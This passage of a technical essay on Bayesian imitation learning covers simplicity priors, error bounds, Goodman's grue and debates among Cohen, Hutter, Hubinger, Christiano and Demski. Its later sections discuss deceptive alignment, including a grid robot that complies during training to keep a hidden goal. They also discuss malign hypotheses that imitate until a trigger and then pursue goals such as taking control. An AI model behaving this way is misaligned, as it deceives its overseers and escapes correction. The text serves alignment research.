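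The guarantee is weaker for random demonstrators, because two people following the same random policy soon produce different histories. We then have to compare the probability distributions over whole histories. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the fact that if we score each history between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score is lower than the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance between these distributions. The squared distance is at most the total KL divergence, so a remaining error of 0.01 nats allows a shortfall of up to 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a deterministic demonstrator.

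Errors also compound again if the demonstrator is not on the list of policies. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some policy on the list has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the demonstrator over whole histories of T steps, but fitting by log loss selects a policy whose squared distance is of order ε²T, until it reaches a constant. If ε² is 0.001, the list contains an excellent approximation, but the selected policy may be useless after about a thousand steps. They prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can avoid an error factor proportional to T in the worst case. An estimator that compares whole histories can avoid it, but requires an impractical optimisation. This matters for any imitator with limited computing time, because its list will omit some demonstrators.

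### Continuous actions and noisy demonstrators

With continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints, the imitator almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so their histories diverge at once. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with T in some control problems. Even infinitely long recordings of the demonstrator do not help.

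Roboticists often use action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that without chunking, error can compound as fast as 2^T over T steps. If a policy predicts the demonstrator well over chunks of k actions, the factor drops to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). For 100 steps in chunks of 10, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 26 billion, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. A policy can achieve the same reduction without chunks if it picks one action at a time but bases each on an earlier state.

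Noise in the demonstrations causes a different problem if the aim is to copy what the demonstrator meant to do. If a worker slips at random on 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from fixed recordings of a noisy demonstrator has a worst-case error that depends exponentially on T. The imitators in Cohen and colleagues' theory avoid this problem because they only predict what the demonstrator actually does, including the slips.

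### Why the imitator's own actions are not evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model built from recordings of the expert will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

Now an imitator plays without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, and the imitator picks one at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that it has picked the box with the prize, although the true chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The imitator's choice carries no information about where the prize is because, unlike the expert's, it did not depend on the prize's location.

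The proposed remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions. When the imitator applies Bayes' rule, it leaves out the probability of its own action given the prize's location but keeps the probability of what it sees afterwards. If it opens a box and finds a frog, it can still conclude that the prize is in the other box.

Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion disappears when the imitator can see everything the expert's choice depends on. A Bayesian imitator rarely can, because it doesn't know the expert's policy.

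At the help desk, this mistake would break the guarantee on total error. After a thousand weekday answers, suppose the imitator handles the first Saturday message itself and draws "answer", which has probability 8/9. If it counts that answer as the worker's, the weight on the weekend rule drops to zero, even though the worker follows that rule. The only remaining hypothesis that allows forwarding is the coin flip, which has almost no weight after a thousand weekdays. When the worker returns and forwards the next Saturday message, the imitator's loss is about 1,000 bits, compared with a proven limit of 5.36 bits over all time for an imitator that counts only the worker's actions.

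### A learner frozen after training

The bound also assumes that learning never stops. Hutter writes that total bounds suit an online setting, where data keep arriving, but "give no guarantee on the next instance" after a fixed number of observations.

Suppose a company freezes the help-desk imitator after a thousand weekdays, so that its posterior weights never change. It then answers each Saturday message with probability 8/9, although the worker would forward all of them. An imitator that saw the worker forward the first one would make a 3.17-bit error once and then predict correctly. The frozen one makes the same error on every message. At one message each Saturday, that is about 46 wrong answers and 165 bits of error a year, and the total grows without limit.

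Leaving the weights unfrozen does not help much if the imitator takes every action, because its own actions are not evidence and the weights don't change until the demonstrator acts again. Cohen and colleagues object to separating training from deployment because doing so assumes the imitator's actions won't lead it into situations unlike its training data. Their example is a software sales representative who deals with potential clients by email. The representative can't restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate all the clients' needs. Their imitator keeps asking the demonstrator for help, though less and less often.

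### The exchange between Bushnaq and Gillen

In 2025, Bushnaq and another commenter on Wyeth's post, Gillen, disagreed about how reassuring the bound is. Bushnaq argued that a version of Solomonoff's method with limits on program length and running time still behaves sensibly, because it keeps a similar bound on total error. Gillen replied that a time limit would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, leaving whatever programs happened to predict well, possibly including programs that are themselves learners. Gillen asked how anyone could know that such a program would generalise well and have no goals of its own.

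Bushnaq answered, "Because we have the prediction error bounds." Gillen objected that a program with goals could also predict extremely well on average, keep its error far below the bound, and wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction that served its goals. It might also make false predictions about actions nobody was likely to take, which the data would never test.

Gillen is right about what the bound can exclude, but the bound is stronger than "asymptotic or average-case" suggests, because it limits total expected error from the first step onwards. It still allows individual errors. If a program with 99% of the posterior weight departs from the demonstrator once, by choosing an action the demonstrator would never take, the error at that step is about 4.6 nats, well within a limit of 693. The bound does restrict repeated errors, provided that the demonstrator's real action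 then enters the record. A program that gave that action zero probability loses all its weight. This correction doesn't happen if the imitator is acting alone or has stopped learning.

Bushnaq conceded that the bound fails for real computers if a program can do something other than output predictions, such as tricking the hardware it runs on. But Gillen's scenario also requires a program with goals to gain substantial posterior weight, and the two disagreed about whether one would. Bushnaq doubted that a separate learner would dominate the posterior, because a general-purpose learner running some other program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. Gillen replied that many kinds of learner could easily have shorter descriptions than a moderately complex world.

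## How the imitator predicts behaviour in a situation it has never seen

Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they disagree about something the demonstrator did. For a record x and hypotheses H and H′,

posterior odds of H′ to H = prior odds × (probability H′ gave to the actions in x) / (probability H gave to them).

If the two hypotheses gave every past action the same probability, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, however many actions the record holds. When H and H′ first disagree about a situation, the odds between them therefore depend only on the prior, which under the simplicity prior means the difference in program length. On the help-desk imitator's first Saturday, for example, a three-bit difference in length set the odds at 8 to 1.

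### Building a hypothesis that deviates

The weekend rule was in that example because a designer put it on the list. A list of every program includes the rule without anyone having to add it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for turning any hypothesis into one that deviates from it.

The recipe needs an event E, which they define as a set of possible histories. The event happens at the first step when the history so far belongs to the set, and it is unprecedented until then. It can be as plain as "a message arrives in French". It can also concern consequences, as in their example of a history after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Now take any hypothesis H and any computable behaviour B, from staying silent to pursuing some goal, and write this program:

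*If E has never happened, do what H does. Otherwise, do what B does.*

The new program H′ contains H's program, a program that recognises E, a program for B, and a few fixed instructions that join them. In the kind of language the theory uses, every program marks its own end, so the parts need no separators. Hence

length of H′ ≤ length of H + K(E) + K(B) + d,

where d is the length of the joining instructions and doesn't depend on H, E or B. Each extra bit halves the weight, so

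weight of H′ ≥ 2^(−K(E) − K(B) − d) × weight of H.

H′ runs H until E happens, so the two make identical predictions up to that point. The inequality therefore holds for their posterior weights after any record without E.

It also holds for every H at once, which matters because an imitator seldom narrows its hypotheses down to one. For example, a thousand hypotheses might each have a thousandth of the weight. Each has a version that switches to B when E happens, and together these versions have at least 2^(−K(E) − K(B) − d) of the whole posterior. Cohen and colleagues base their theorem about reward-seeking systems on this fact.

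The extra length can be smaller than the great many bits it would take to recognise French from scratch in any real programming language. A program that predicts how a multilingual worker replies must already contain something that tells languages apart, and the deviating version can reuse it.

### When the event arrives

Suppose E, B and the joining instructions add 10 bits to "always answers". The deviation then starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 against the plain rule, so its probability is 1/1,025 if these are the only two hypotheses left. With 30 extra bits, it is about one in a billion. The table gives the imitator's loss in each case when the demonstrator handles the situation, assuming the two hypotheses rule out each other's actions.

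| Extra bits | Probability of the deviation when E first happens | Loss if the demonstrator acts as usual | Loss if the demonstrator deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits |
| 30 | 0.00000009% | about a billionth of a bit | 30 bits |

If the worker answers the first French message, a hypothesis that gave forwarding a probability of 1 loses all its weight. A hypothesis that gave forwarding a lower probability loses weight more slowly. If B assigns equal probability to answering and forwarding, one normal answer only halves its odds, from 1:1,024 to 1:2,048.

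The correction happens only if the worker handles the message. If the imitator handles it, the odds don't change, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence. The imitator therefore has the same 1-in-1,025 chance of forwarding each message until the worker next acts. Over a thousand messages, it would have a 62% chance of forwarding at least one.

Slight variants of the failed deviation also survive the test. "Forward everything from the second French message onwards" correctly predicted an answer to the first one, and it takes only a few more bits to describe. The imitator's doubt of about 2^(−K(n)) after n identical answers comes from the same construction, with the deviation set to begin after n answers.

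### Why the plain rule usually wins

In most new situations, the simplicity prior does what anyone would want. A program that compresses a record exploits some regularity in it, and that regularity carries over to the next case unless further instructions stop it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with two toy Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones, and it is longer because it needs a counter, a test and a second print command to stop printing zeros and switch to ones.

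Some older methods can't extend a rule this firmly. Suppose an imitator, as in Laplace's rule of succession, treats the worker's rate of answering as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and starts with all values equally likely. After a thousand answers and no forwards, it gives the next answer a probability of 1,001/1,002. Yet it gives only a 50% chance that the worker will answer all of the next thousand messages, and zero chance that the worker will answer every message forever. More data won't raise the last figure because, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, a universal claim that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability.

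The universal mixture avoids this problem because it gives every computable rule a positive weight. Rathmanner and Hutter apply the convergence theorem to the claim that all ravens are black. If a computable source never produces a non-black raven, the mixture's probability for the claim tends to 1 with probability 1, even if the observations are not independent.

There are infinitely many deviations, so one might worry that their tiny weights add up to something large. The limit of 1 on the combined weight of all programs, known as Kraft's inequality, rules this out for the deviations that the recipe produces. Fix a hypothesis H and add up the weights of its deviating versions, over all programs for E and all programs for B. Each of the two sums is at most 1, so

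total weight of the deviating versions ≤ 2^(−d) × weight of H.

If the joining instructions take 5 bits, all these deviations together have at most 1/32 of H's weight. Each deviation switches to B at most once along any one future, so the weights of the deviations that switch at each step, summed over all steps, are also at most 1/32 of H's weight, however long the imitator runs.

This limit covers only programs that contain H as a part. A shorter program may produce the same behaviour, as the weekend rule did. That rule was only three bits longer than "always answers", so it could not have included 5 bits of joining instructions. Still, all deviations share a fixed total weight, so the sum of their risks is finite.

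### An exception nobody demonstrated

Now suppose the worker answers every message except those that threaten legal action, which go to the company's lawyer. This exception adds 12 bits to the program, and the record contains no such threats, so the imitator assigns "always answers" 4,096 times the probability of the true rule. When the first threat arrives, the imitator assigns a probability of 4,096/4,097, or 99.98%, to answering it.

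The imitator is confidently wrong here. If the record had shown the worker answering a legal threat, the imitator would give answering the next one a probability of almost exactly 100%. Its predictions from a tested rule and an untested one therefore differ by about 0.02 percentage points. Someone who looked only at these predictions could hardly tell whether they came from the evidence or the prior.

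If the worker happens to handle the first threat, the imitator loses 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, and immediately switches from the plain rule to the exception. A 1,000-bit limit on total loss allows 83 losses of this size. If the imitator handles the first threat instead, it almost certainly answers, and it will do the same with later threats.

Real demonstrators probably have many exceptions like this one. People have special rules for fires, fraud and threats, and those are the situations an ordinary record is most likely to lack.

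A wider record can help. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest placing background knowledge before the observations, so that the predictor treats it as earlier data. If the record also covers forty other help-desk workers, all of whom forward legal threats, any good hypothesis must contain the rule about threats. A program that applies this rule to everyone is shorter than one that exempts this worker, so the plain rule is now the exception. If the exemption takes 8 bits, the odds favour forwarding by 256 to 1, although nobody has seen this worker face a threat. The same arithmetic would mislead the imitator about a worker who does answer such messages.

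### Grue, and the choice of programming language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem in 1955 using a word he invented, "grue", and it remains unsolved. Under the definition in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025), an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald discovered after that time.

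"All emeralds are grue" is a deviating hypothesis in which H is "green", E is the arrival of the chosen time, and B is "blue". Goodman argued that whether it is less simple than "all emeralds are green" depends on the vocabulary. In English it is longer because it has to mention a date. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green afterwards), the ordinary hypothesis has to mention the date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the ordinary hypothesis in that language: emeralds are grue until 1 January 2030, and bleen from then on.

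The same paper pokes fun at people who would speak this way, and remarks that anyone whose basic concepts run "against the grain of the world" should expect to predict badly. The remark is surely true, but it gives no method for telling in advance which concepts fit the world, and the paper does not present it as a solution. Scorzato adds that a solution for the word "grue" alone would not be enough. This is because the recipe for deviating hypotheses works with any event in place of the date and any behaviour in place of the colour blue.

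For an imitator, the vocabulary is the programming language that determines description lengths. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however complex, has a description length of 1 on some universal machine. They consider such machines a philosophical nuisance, like a computer with one enormous arbitrary number wired into its hardware. They propose using only "natural" machines, which can run one another's programs through short interpreters.

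The short-interpreter condition excludes absurd machines, but it is far too coarse to settle which of two hypotheses is more probable when their lengths differ by only 12 bits. Suppose the interpreters between two languages are 100 bits long in each direction, about as much information as twelve typed characters. Switching languages can then change the difference in length between two hypotheses by as much as 200 bits. A change of 13 bits would be enough to make the worker's unseen exception more probable than the plain rule.

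Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves more generally that for any finite record and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, we can choose a language that gives those hypotheses any relative lengths we like. Muhlstein also argues that no language is inherently simpler than another. Whichever one we start from looks simplest, because every other language then needs an interpreter. Rathmanner and Hutter run into the same difficulty when they look for the most natural reference machine, and they admit that the search is circular.

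They counter that the choice of machine matters only for short records, because predictions from different machines converge as the record grows. This is compatible with Muhlstein's claim, because the two claims differ in whether the machines or the sequence is fixed first. As Sterkenburg explains, the description lengths per symbol on any two fixed machines converge as a sequence grows, but if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence, the lengths can differ by any amount.

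A designer has to choose the language before the data arrive, which is the order that favours Rathmanner and Hutter. But their convergence result concerns predictions about the sequence that actually unfolds, so it doesn't help the imitator here. A record with no legal threats in it, however long, need not bring two languages any closer on how the worker would handle one. Neth makes the corresponding point that, after any finite number of green emeralds, long-run convergence gives no reason to expect the next to be green rather than grue.

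Neth also shows that the appeal to the long run is weaker than it looks for any predictor that a computer can run. By Putnam's argument, every such predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations to the universal mixture may exclude different sequences, and then no theorem guarantees that they will ever agree. In an extreme case, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip and the other gives probability one to every bit being zero. After a million zeros, they still give the next zero probabilities of one half and one. A designer could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would be the kind of substantive assumption about the world that the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

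### How quickly simple new events run out

More data does remove some deviations, because it makes unprecedented events familiar. Once the worker has answered messages in a dozen languages, "the first message in French" can no longer be a trigger. The remaining triggers tend to have longer descriptions, so the deviations that use them have less weight. If descriptions lengthened quickly, a large record would protect well even in new situations.

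Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps increases, the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually stays below the logarithm of the number of steps, and even below the logarithm of that logarithm.

The proof uses mundane events of the form "it is now step T". Such an event is unprecedented until step T, and its description length is K(T) up to a constant. The proof therefore only needs the smallest value of K(T) among steps after the present one. Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin worked out how this minimum behaves in 1970, and a short argument shows why the result is so extreme.

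Let f be any computable function that tends to infinity and, for simplicity, never decreases. Let t(k) be the first step at which f reaches the whole number k. A program can find t(k) from k by calculating f step by step until it reaches k. The description of t(k) is therefore at most a constant longer than the description of k, which takes no more than about 2 log2 k bits. At any step between t(k − 1) and t(k), f is already at least k − 1, but t(k) is still to come and takes only about 2 log2 k bits to describe, which is far below k − 1 for large k.

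Some simple numbers are very large. A stack of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below, equals 2^65536, which has 19,729 digits, but a short program can compute it. Until the time step with that number, the simplest event yet to occur can always be described by a program at most a constant longer than that one. No learner will ever run for that many steps.

This example also shows a weakness in the proposition, which covers events at any later time, including times long after the imitator has ceased to exist, when they can do no harm. Powers of two give a more useful estimate, since an imitator at step t always reaches the next one by step 2t. The description length of 2^j is that of j plus a constant, or roughly log2 j bits plus smaller terms. The value of log2 j is 4.3 for j = 20 (about a million steps) and 4.9 for j = 30 (about a billion steps). If we ignore the smaller terms, a thousand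 times more data reduces the weight of a deviation at the next power of two by only about a third.

As a practical parallel, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This example shows that new situations keep arriving, but not how long their descriptions are or how often hypotheses with appreciable weight disagree about them. Kraft's inequality also implies that an imitator can never meet more than 1,024 new events with descriptions of 10 bits or fewer.

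## Whether goal-directed hypotheses are simpler than human-like ones

The recipe for deviating hypotheses always gives a longer program than the one it starts from, so the simplicity prior favours the original. A shorter program that matched the demonstrator's record and then deviated would be a bigger problem for the imitator. The main candidates are programs that pursue goals. A malign hypothesis contains an agent that imitates the demonstrator for as long as this serves the agent's own goals, whereas an honest hypothesis models the demonstrator in every situation. If the shortest malign hypothesis were 20 bits shorter than the shortest honest one, it would start with about a million times the weight, and that ratio would hold for as long as the two predicted the record equally well.

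Goal-directed programs can be short. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of a maze. If the maze has 1,000 two-way turns, a typical route takes about 1,000 bits to list. A general method for solving mazes of any size might take only 300 bits. A preference for short programs can therefore select one that searches for good actions, even if training involved only a single maze.

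Imitating people may add to this tendency. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a program able to reason about how people plan could probably use the same machinery to plan for itself. Even a hypothesis that faithfully models a human is therefore likely to contain a planner. The dispute is about what that planner aims at and what limits it has.

### Planning without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that an imitator with a simplicity prior should learn a good approximation of the process behind human decisions, including the planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the imitator might plan in ways nobody intended. For example, the demonstrator might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters, and allowed that mistakes in imitation may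 be fairly harmless.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, turn the worry into a four-step argument:

1. Doing a task as well as possible is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would.
2. At some point, the simplest description of some of the recorded human actions will be that they achieve a goal optimally.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue that goal optimally, and not as a human would.
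4. The optimal way to pursue most goals involves taking complete control of humanity, so as to put every available resource into them.

They accept the first step for the sake of argument and reject the next two. Against step 2, they point out that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense step 4 requires. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper do not seize the world's resources to make sure it turns out well. They say that "competence" means ordinary careful work when the argument compares the imitator with the data, but world domination when it predicts what the imitator will do.

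Under Bayes' rule, training data can outweigh a large advantage in simplicity. Suppose an imitation learner is trained on a help-desk worker's replies, and describing the worker's human limitations takes 500 bits. The hypothesis that the worker is a perfect planner then starts with 2^500 times the weight of the human-like hypothesis. If the perfect-planner hypothesis gives each actual reply half the probability that the human-like one does, 500 replies cancel that advantage. Another 20 make the human-like hypothesis about a million times as probable.

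Their objection to step 3 is that the imitator has to explain all the data at once, and a hypothesis in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few special ones is a cumbersome way to do that. This objection is less secure because it rests on an unproven claim about program length. Suppose the worker tries to close support tickets and never thinks more than a week ahead. A program that tries to close as many tickets as possible over all future time might answer every routine message as the worker would, because none of them offers a long-term advantage. It would first behave differently from a program with the one-week limit when a customer accidentally sends the worker an administrator's password. If the limit takes 12 bits to describe and nothing in the record has tested it, the odds favour the unlimited planner by 4,096 to 1.

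As with the legal threats, a broader record makes this less likely if the same limit explains many other recorded choices. How broad the record must be is an open question.

Cohen and Hutter also argue more generally that an imitator that caused human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept extinction if they did. This is good evidence against hypotheses that behave this way in familiar circumstances. It is weaker evidence about an imitator with powers that no demonstrator ever had, because the record contains no examples of what the demonstrator would do with them.

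### A subroutine that directs attention

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an argument in 2008 that starts from the work of prediction itself. In Cohen and Hutter's version, it has five steps:

1. To imitate people, a learner has to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
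4. For most goals, the best plan begins with taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the program that directs attention will realise this and act on it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that step 4 is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas making an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main reply compares two models that this part of the program, the subagent, might have of the effects of its actions. The narrow model (their Model N) covers only how an action changes the course of a computation that ends in a prediction. In the wide model (Model M), the same action changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

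Both the narrow and the wide model fit the subagent's experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. An unusual calculation might disturb the hardware enough to have an outside effect, but until that first happens, the subagent has no evidence for the wide model. If the narrow model is much simpler, the subagent also has no reason to look for such effects.

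Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model requires more than the detailed picture of Earth that the subagent already needs to predict people well. That picture includes the computer on which the subagent runs, but it contains only the action the subagent does take, and a planner has to compare actions it might take. The wide model therefore needs additional machinery to find the right computer in the picture and change its state to match each option. In the narrow model, the action is a variable that the subagent can set to any value.

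Nobody has measured how many bits the additional machinery takes, but the reply works even if the number is small. If the machinery takes 40 bits, a subagent with its own simplicity prior would initially consider the wide model about a trillion times less probable than the narrow one. The reply assumes, however, that the subagent prefers simple explanations and measures simplicity in a language in which the narrow model is shorter.

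The reply is also much stronger for a subagent that cares only about the current prediction than for one that also cares about later predictions. In online imitation, a subagent that can read the history of what the imitator did and how the world responded has plenty of evidence that finished outputs affect the world. It could use those outputs to make its future work easier, for example by steering customers toward dull requests. Cohen and Hutter argue that subagents should have only those properties that help the predictor, and caring about later predictions doesn't obviously help. But it needn't hurt either, as long as it makes no difference to the recorded predictions. The goal with the shorter program then gets more weight, and the reply does not compare the two programs' lengths.

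Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a program that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree but say that the ability is harmless until something carries out the plans. A simulated person's plan to manufacture computers might include emails and bank transfers. Working out this plan produces a list of keystrokes in memory, but no part of the imitator has a goal that pressing the keys would serve.

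### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues explain why a program with its own goals might imitate well for a long time, a behavior they call deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates it with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and training can change its goal only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the remaining three.

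This strategy makes sense only under three conditions:

1. The program has a goal that extends beyond the next round of training.
2. It knows that training selects for some objective, and has an idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

A Bayesian imitator changes only the weights of its hypotheses, so the corresponding threat to a hypothesis is losing posterior weight after a wrong prediction.

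A deceptive program can be simpler than one with the intended objective built in, because it doesn't need to contain a full description of that objective. It can contain a simple goal and infer from its surroundings what training rewards. If the full description takes 10,000 bits, while a simple goal and the instructions for inferring the rest take 2,000, the deceptive program is 8,000 bits shorter.

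But a third kind of program has almost the same advantage. It also works out the objective from its surroundings, but its goal is to pursue whatever objective it finds. Hubinger and colleagues say that description length may favour either kind of program over one with the objective built in. We therefore can't tell from the saving of 8,000 bits whether the winning program will be deceptive. That depends on whether "find out what the demonstrator would do, and do it" takes more or fewer bits to specify than an unrelated goal plus the reasoning that leads from it to good imitation.

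In imitation learning, the honest goal is prediction, which may have a very short description. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger gives the simplicity of this goal as the main reason to think that language models trained purely to predict text won't become deceptive. Hubinger presents this as a guess and adds that prediction could still turn out to be a complex goal.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the examples in the 2019 paper concern systems trained by reward, so an argument about imitators needs separate support. They also argue that a deceptive subagent would have to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. An accurate predictor needs none of these beliefs about itself, and could just as well treat its world as ending when the current computation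 ends. If so, a deceptive subagent needs extra bits for these beliefs.

This objection is strongest against a program that contains little information about computers. A program that imitates people who write about machine learning needs a good model of training anyway. Specifying that the program is itself being trained might then take only a few more bits, though nobody has shown how many.

Their last objection is that the subagent does nothing useful during training. Some part of a deceptive program must calculate what the human would do, and the subagent only approves the answer. Replacing the subagent with a fixed instruction to approve would make the program shorter without changing its predictions on the training data.

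The argument is convincing for programs built in this way, since it simply reverses the steps used to build deviating hypotheses. It fails if the subagent also predicts the human, because removing the subagent would then remove the prediction too. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that overlap between the two parts complicates the argument and say that it is not conclusive.

### Cohen and Christiano on relative length

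The same disagreement had come up in February 2021, when Cohen summarised *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned it in the comments.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis is shorter. A malign hypothesis has to compute the truth about the demonstrator and also when and how to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is an honest hypothesis by itself, and it should be simpler than the whole.

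Christiano replied that a part of a program can have a longer description than the whole. His example was a short program that outputs another program, which the computer then runs. Suppose a simulation of the demonstrator takes a trillion bits to write out, but a short learning procedure can construct it from available data. A program that contains only the learning procedure is far shorter than the simulation it constructs and runs.

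The example refutes the general rule that parts are simpler than wholes. But it does not show that the shortest learning procedure has goals of its own, since an honest procedure could find and run the same simulation. Christiano expected Cohen to answer that an honest program can use any reasoning the malign agent uses. He thought the main difficulty was showing this, and added that if an honest program could always do so, using the simplest model would be safe.

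We can state what Cohen needs more exactly. Suppose that a malign program calculates the honest prediction somewhere in its memory at every step, even when it outputs something else. We could write a second program that runs the malign one and prints this intermediate result. If it takes e bits to say where to find the result and print it, then

length of the shortest honest program ≤ length of the malign program + e.

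With e = 20, no malign program of this kind could have more than about a million times the weight of the shortest honest one. But e might be very large if the calculation is hard to separate from the rest of the program. The malign program may also stop calculating the honest prediction once its own output differs, which is when we would need that prediction.

By the recipe for deviating hypotheses, the shortest malign program is at most K(E) + K(B) + d bits longer than the shortest honest one, where E is the event that triggers the departure and B is the malign behaviour. So even if Cohen is right that malign hypotheses are longer, they may not be much longer.

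Christiano also thought it unwise to rely on the difference being small. He said that if a model has a trillion bits, it would not be surprising for the honest version to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one. That difference is one part in ten billion of the total length, but it would give the malign version 2^100, or about 10^30, times the weight of the honest one. If the honest version were 100 bits shorter instead, the malign version's weight would be negligible. Nobody can estimate the length of a trillion-bit program accurately enough to tell which version is shorter. The size of the gap also affects how often a cautious imitator would have to ask the demonstrator for help.

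Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, agrees with Christiano about what is known. Demski calls it "exactly wrong" to claim we can prove that goal-directed hypotheses are longer because they need a model of the world plus something more. If the world contains agents, a program that predicts it already has to describe goals and planning, so a malign hypothesis may be able to use those descriptions without being any longer. Demski suggests looking for tasks that share no information with agency, where such a proof might succeed, but imitating a person is clearly not such a task.

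Demski adds that even someone who trusts a simplicity prior should expect the true hypothesis only to be among the shortest, not to be the very shortest. Cohen's argument shows that honest hypotheses are simpler than malign versions built from them, but no one has proved that they are simpler than all malign hypotheses.

### Penalising running time

Programs that find a model and then run it are shorter but slower. A prior that penalises running time should therefore count against them. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior of this kind as a way to make near-optimal predictions computable. As Demski explains it, doubling a program's running time lowers its prior probability as much as adding one bit to its length.

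*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three kinds of program. An honest program stores what it needs to do the task. A fast deceptive program stores the same thing but also checks for a sign that training is over, such as the published factors of a very large number. A simple deceptive program stores only a simple goal and works out each time that it should cooperate and how to do so. A table in the paper applies two speed penalties to made-up program lengths and running times. One penalty adds log2 of the number of steps, and the other adds one bit for every 2^30 steps (about a billion).

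| Program | Length in bits | Steps per prediction | Total with logarithmic penalty | Total with one bit per 2^30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,100 | 2^20 | 1,120 | 1,100 |
| Fast deceptive | 1,140 | 2^21 | 1,161 | 1,140 |
| Simple deceptive | 1,000 | 2^40 | 1,040 | 2,024 |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so whether it scores better than the honest program depends on how heavily time is penalized. Under the logarithmic penalty, it scores 80 bits better, although it takes a million times as long to run. Under the steeper penalty, it scores 924 bits worse. The post argues that under most reasonable time penalties, storing a fact is penalized less than working it out again each time, but describes this as an intuition.

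The case is weaker if the simple deceptive program can save its conclusions, because it then needs to work them out only once. Spread over a million predictions, its 2^40 steps come to about 2^20 per prediction, roughly the same as the honest program's. Hubinger (2022) makes this objection in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, and points out that a very strong preference for speed can favour a table of memorised answers, which is useless for any question not in the table.

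### The smallest circuit that does the job

Christiano had suggested studying a purer case in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem. A boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Christiano conjectured that the smallest circuit would not contain an agent with its own goals. Such an agent would have to use some gates to decide whether to predict well. Since the answer during training is always yes, we could replace those gates with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit that always tries to predict well.

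The idea is close to Cohen and Hutter's remark about the rock, and it has a similar problem. Christiano noted that an agent's reasoning might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but we could not prove that by showing how to build it.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the conjecture fails when a task requires learning. Suppose a circuit must classify images from examples supplied with each request. A table of answers grows with the number of possible requests, while a learning procedure of fixed size can handle them all. If the requests vary enough, the smallest circuit will probably contain a learning procedure. That procedure searches for a model that does well on the examples, and the fastest search won't necessarily find the fastest model. The search may instead find a model that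 is easy to specify, which brings back the preference for simple programs and any malign hypotheses that come with it.

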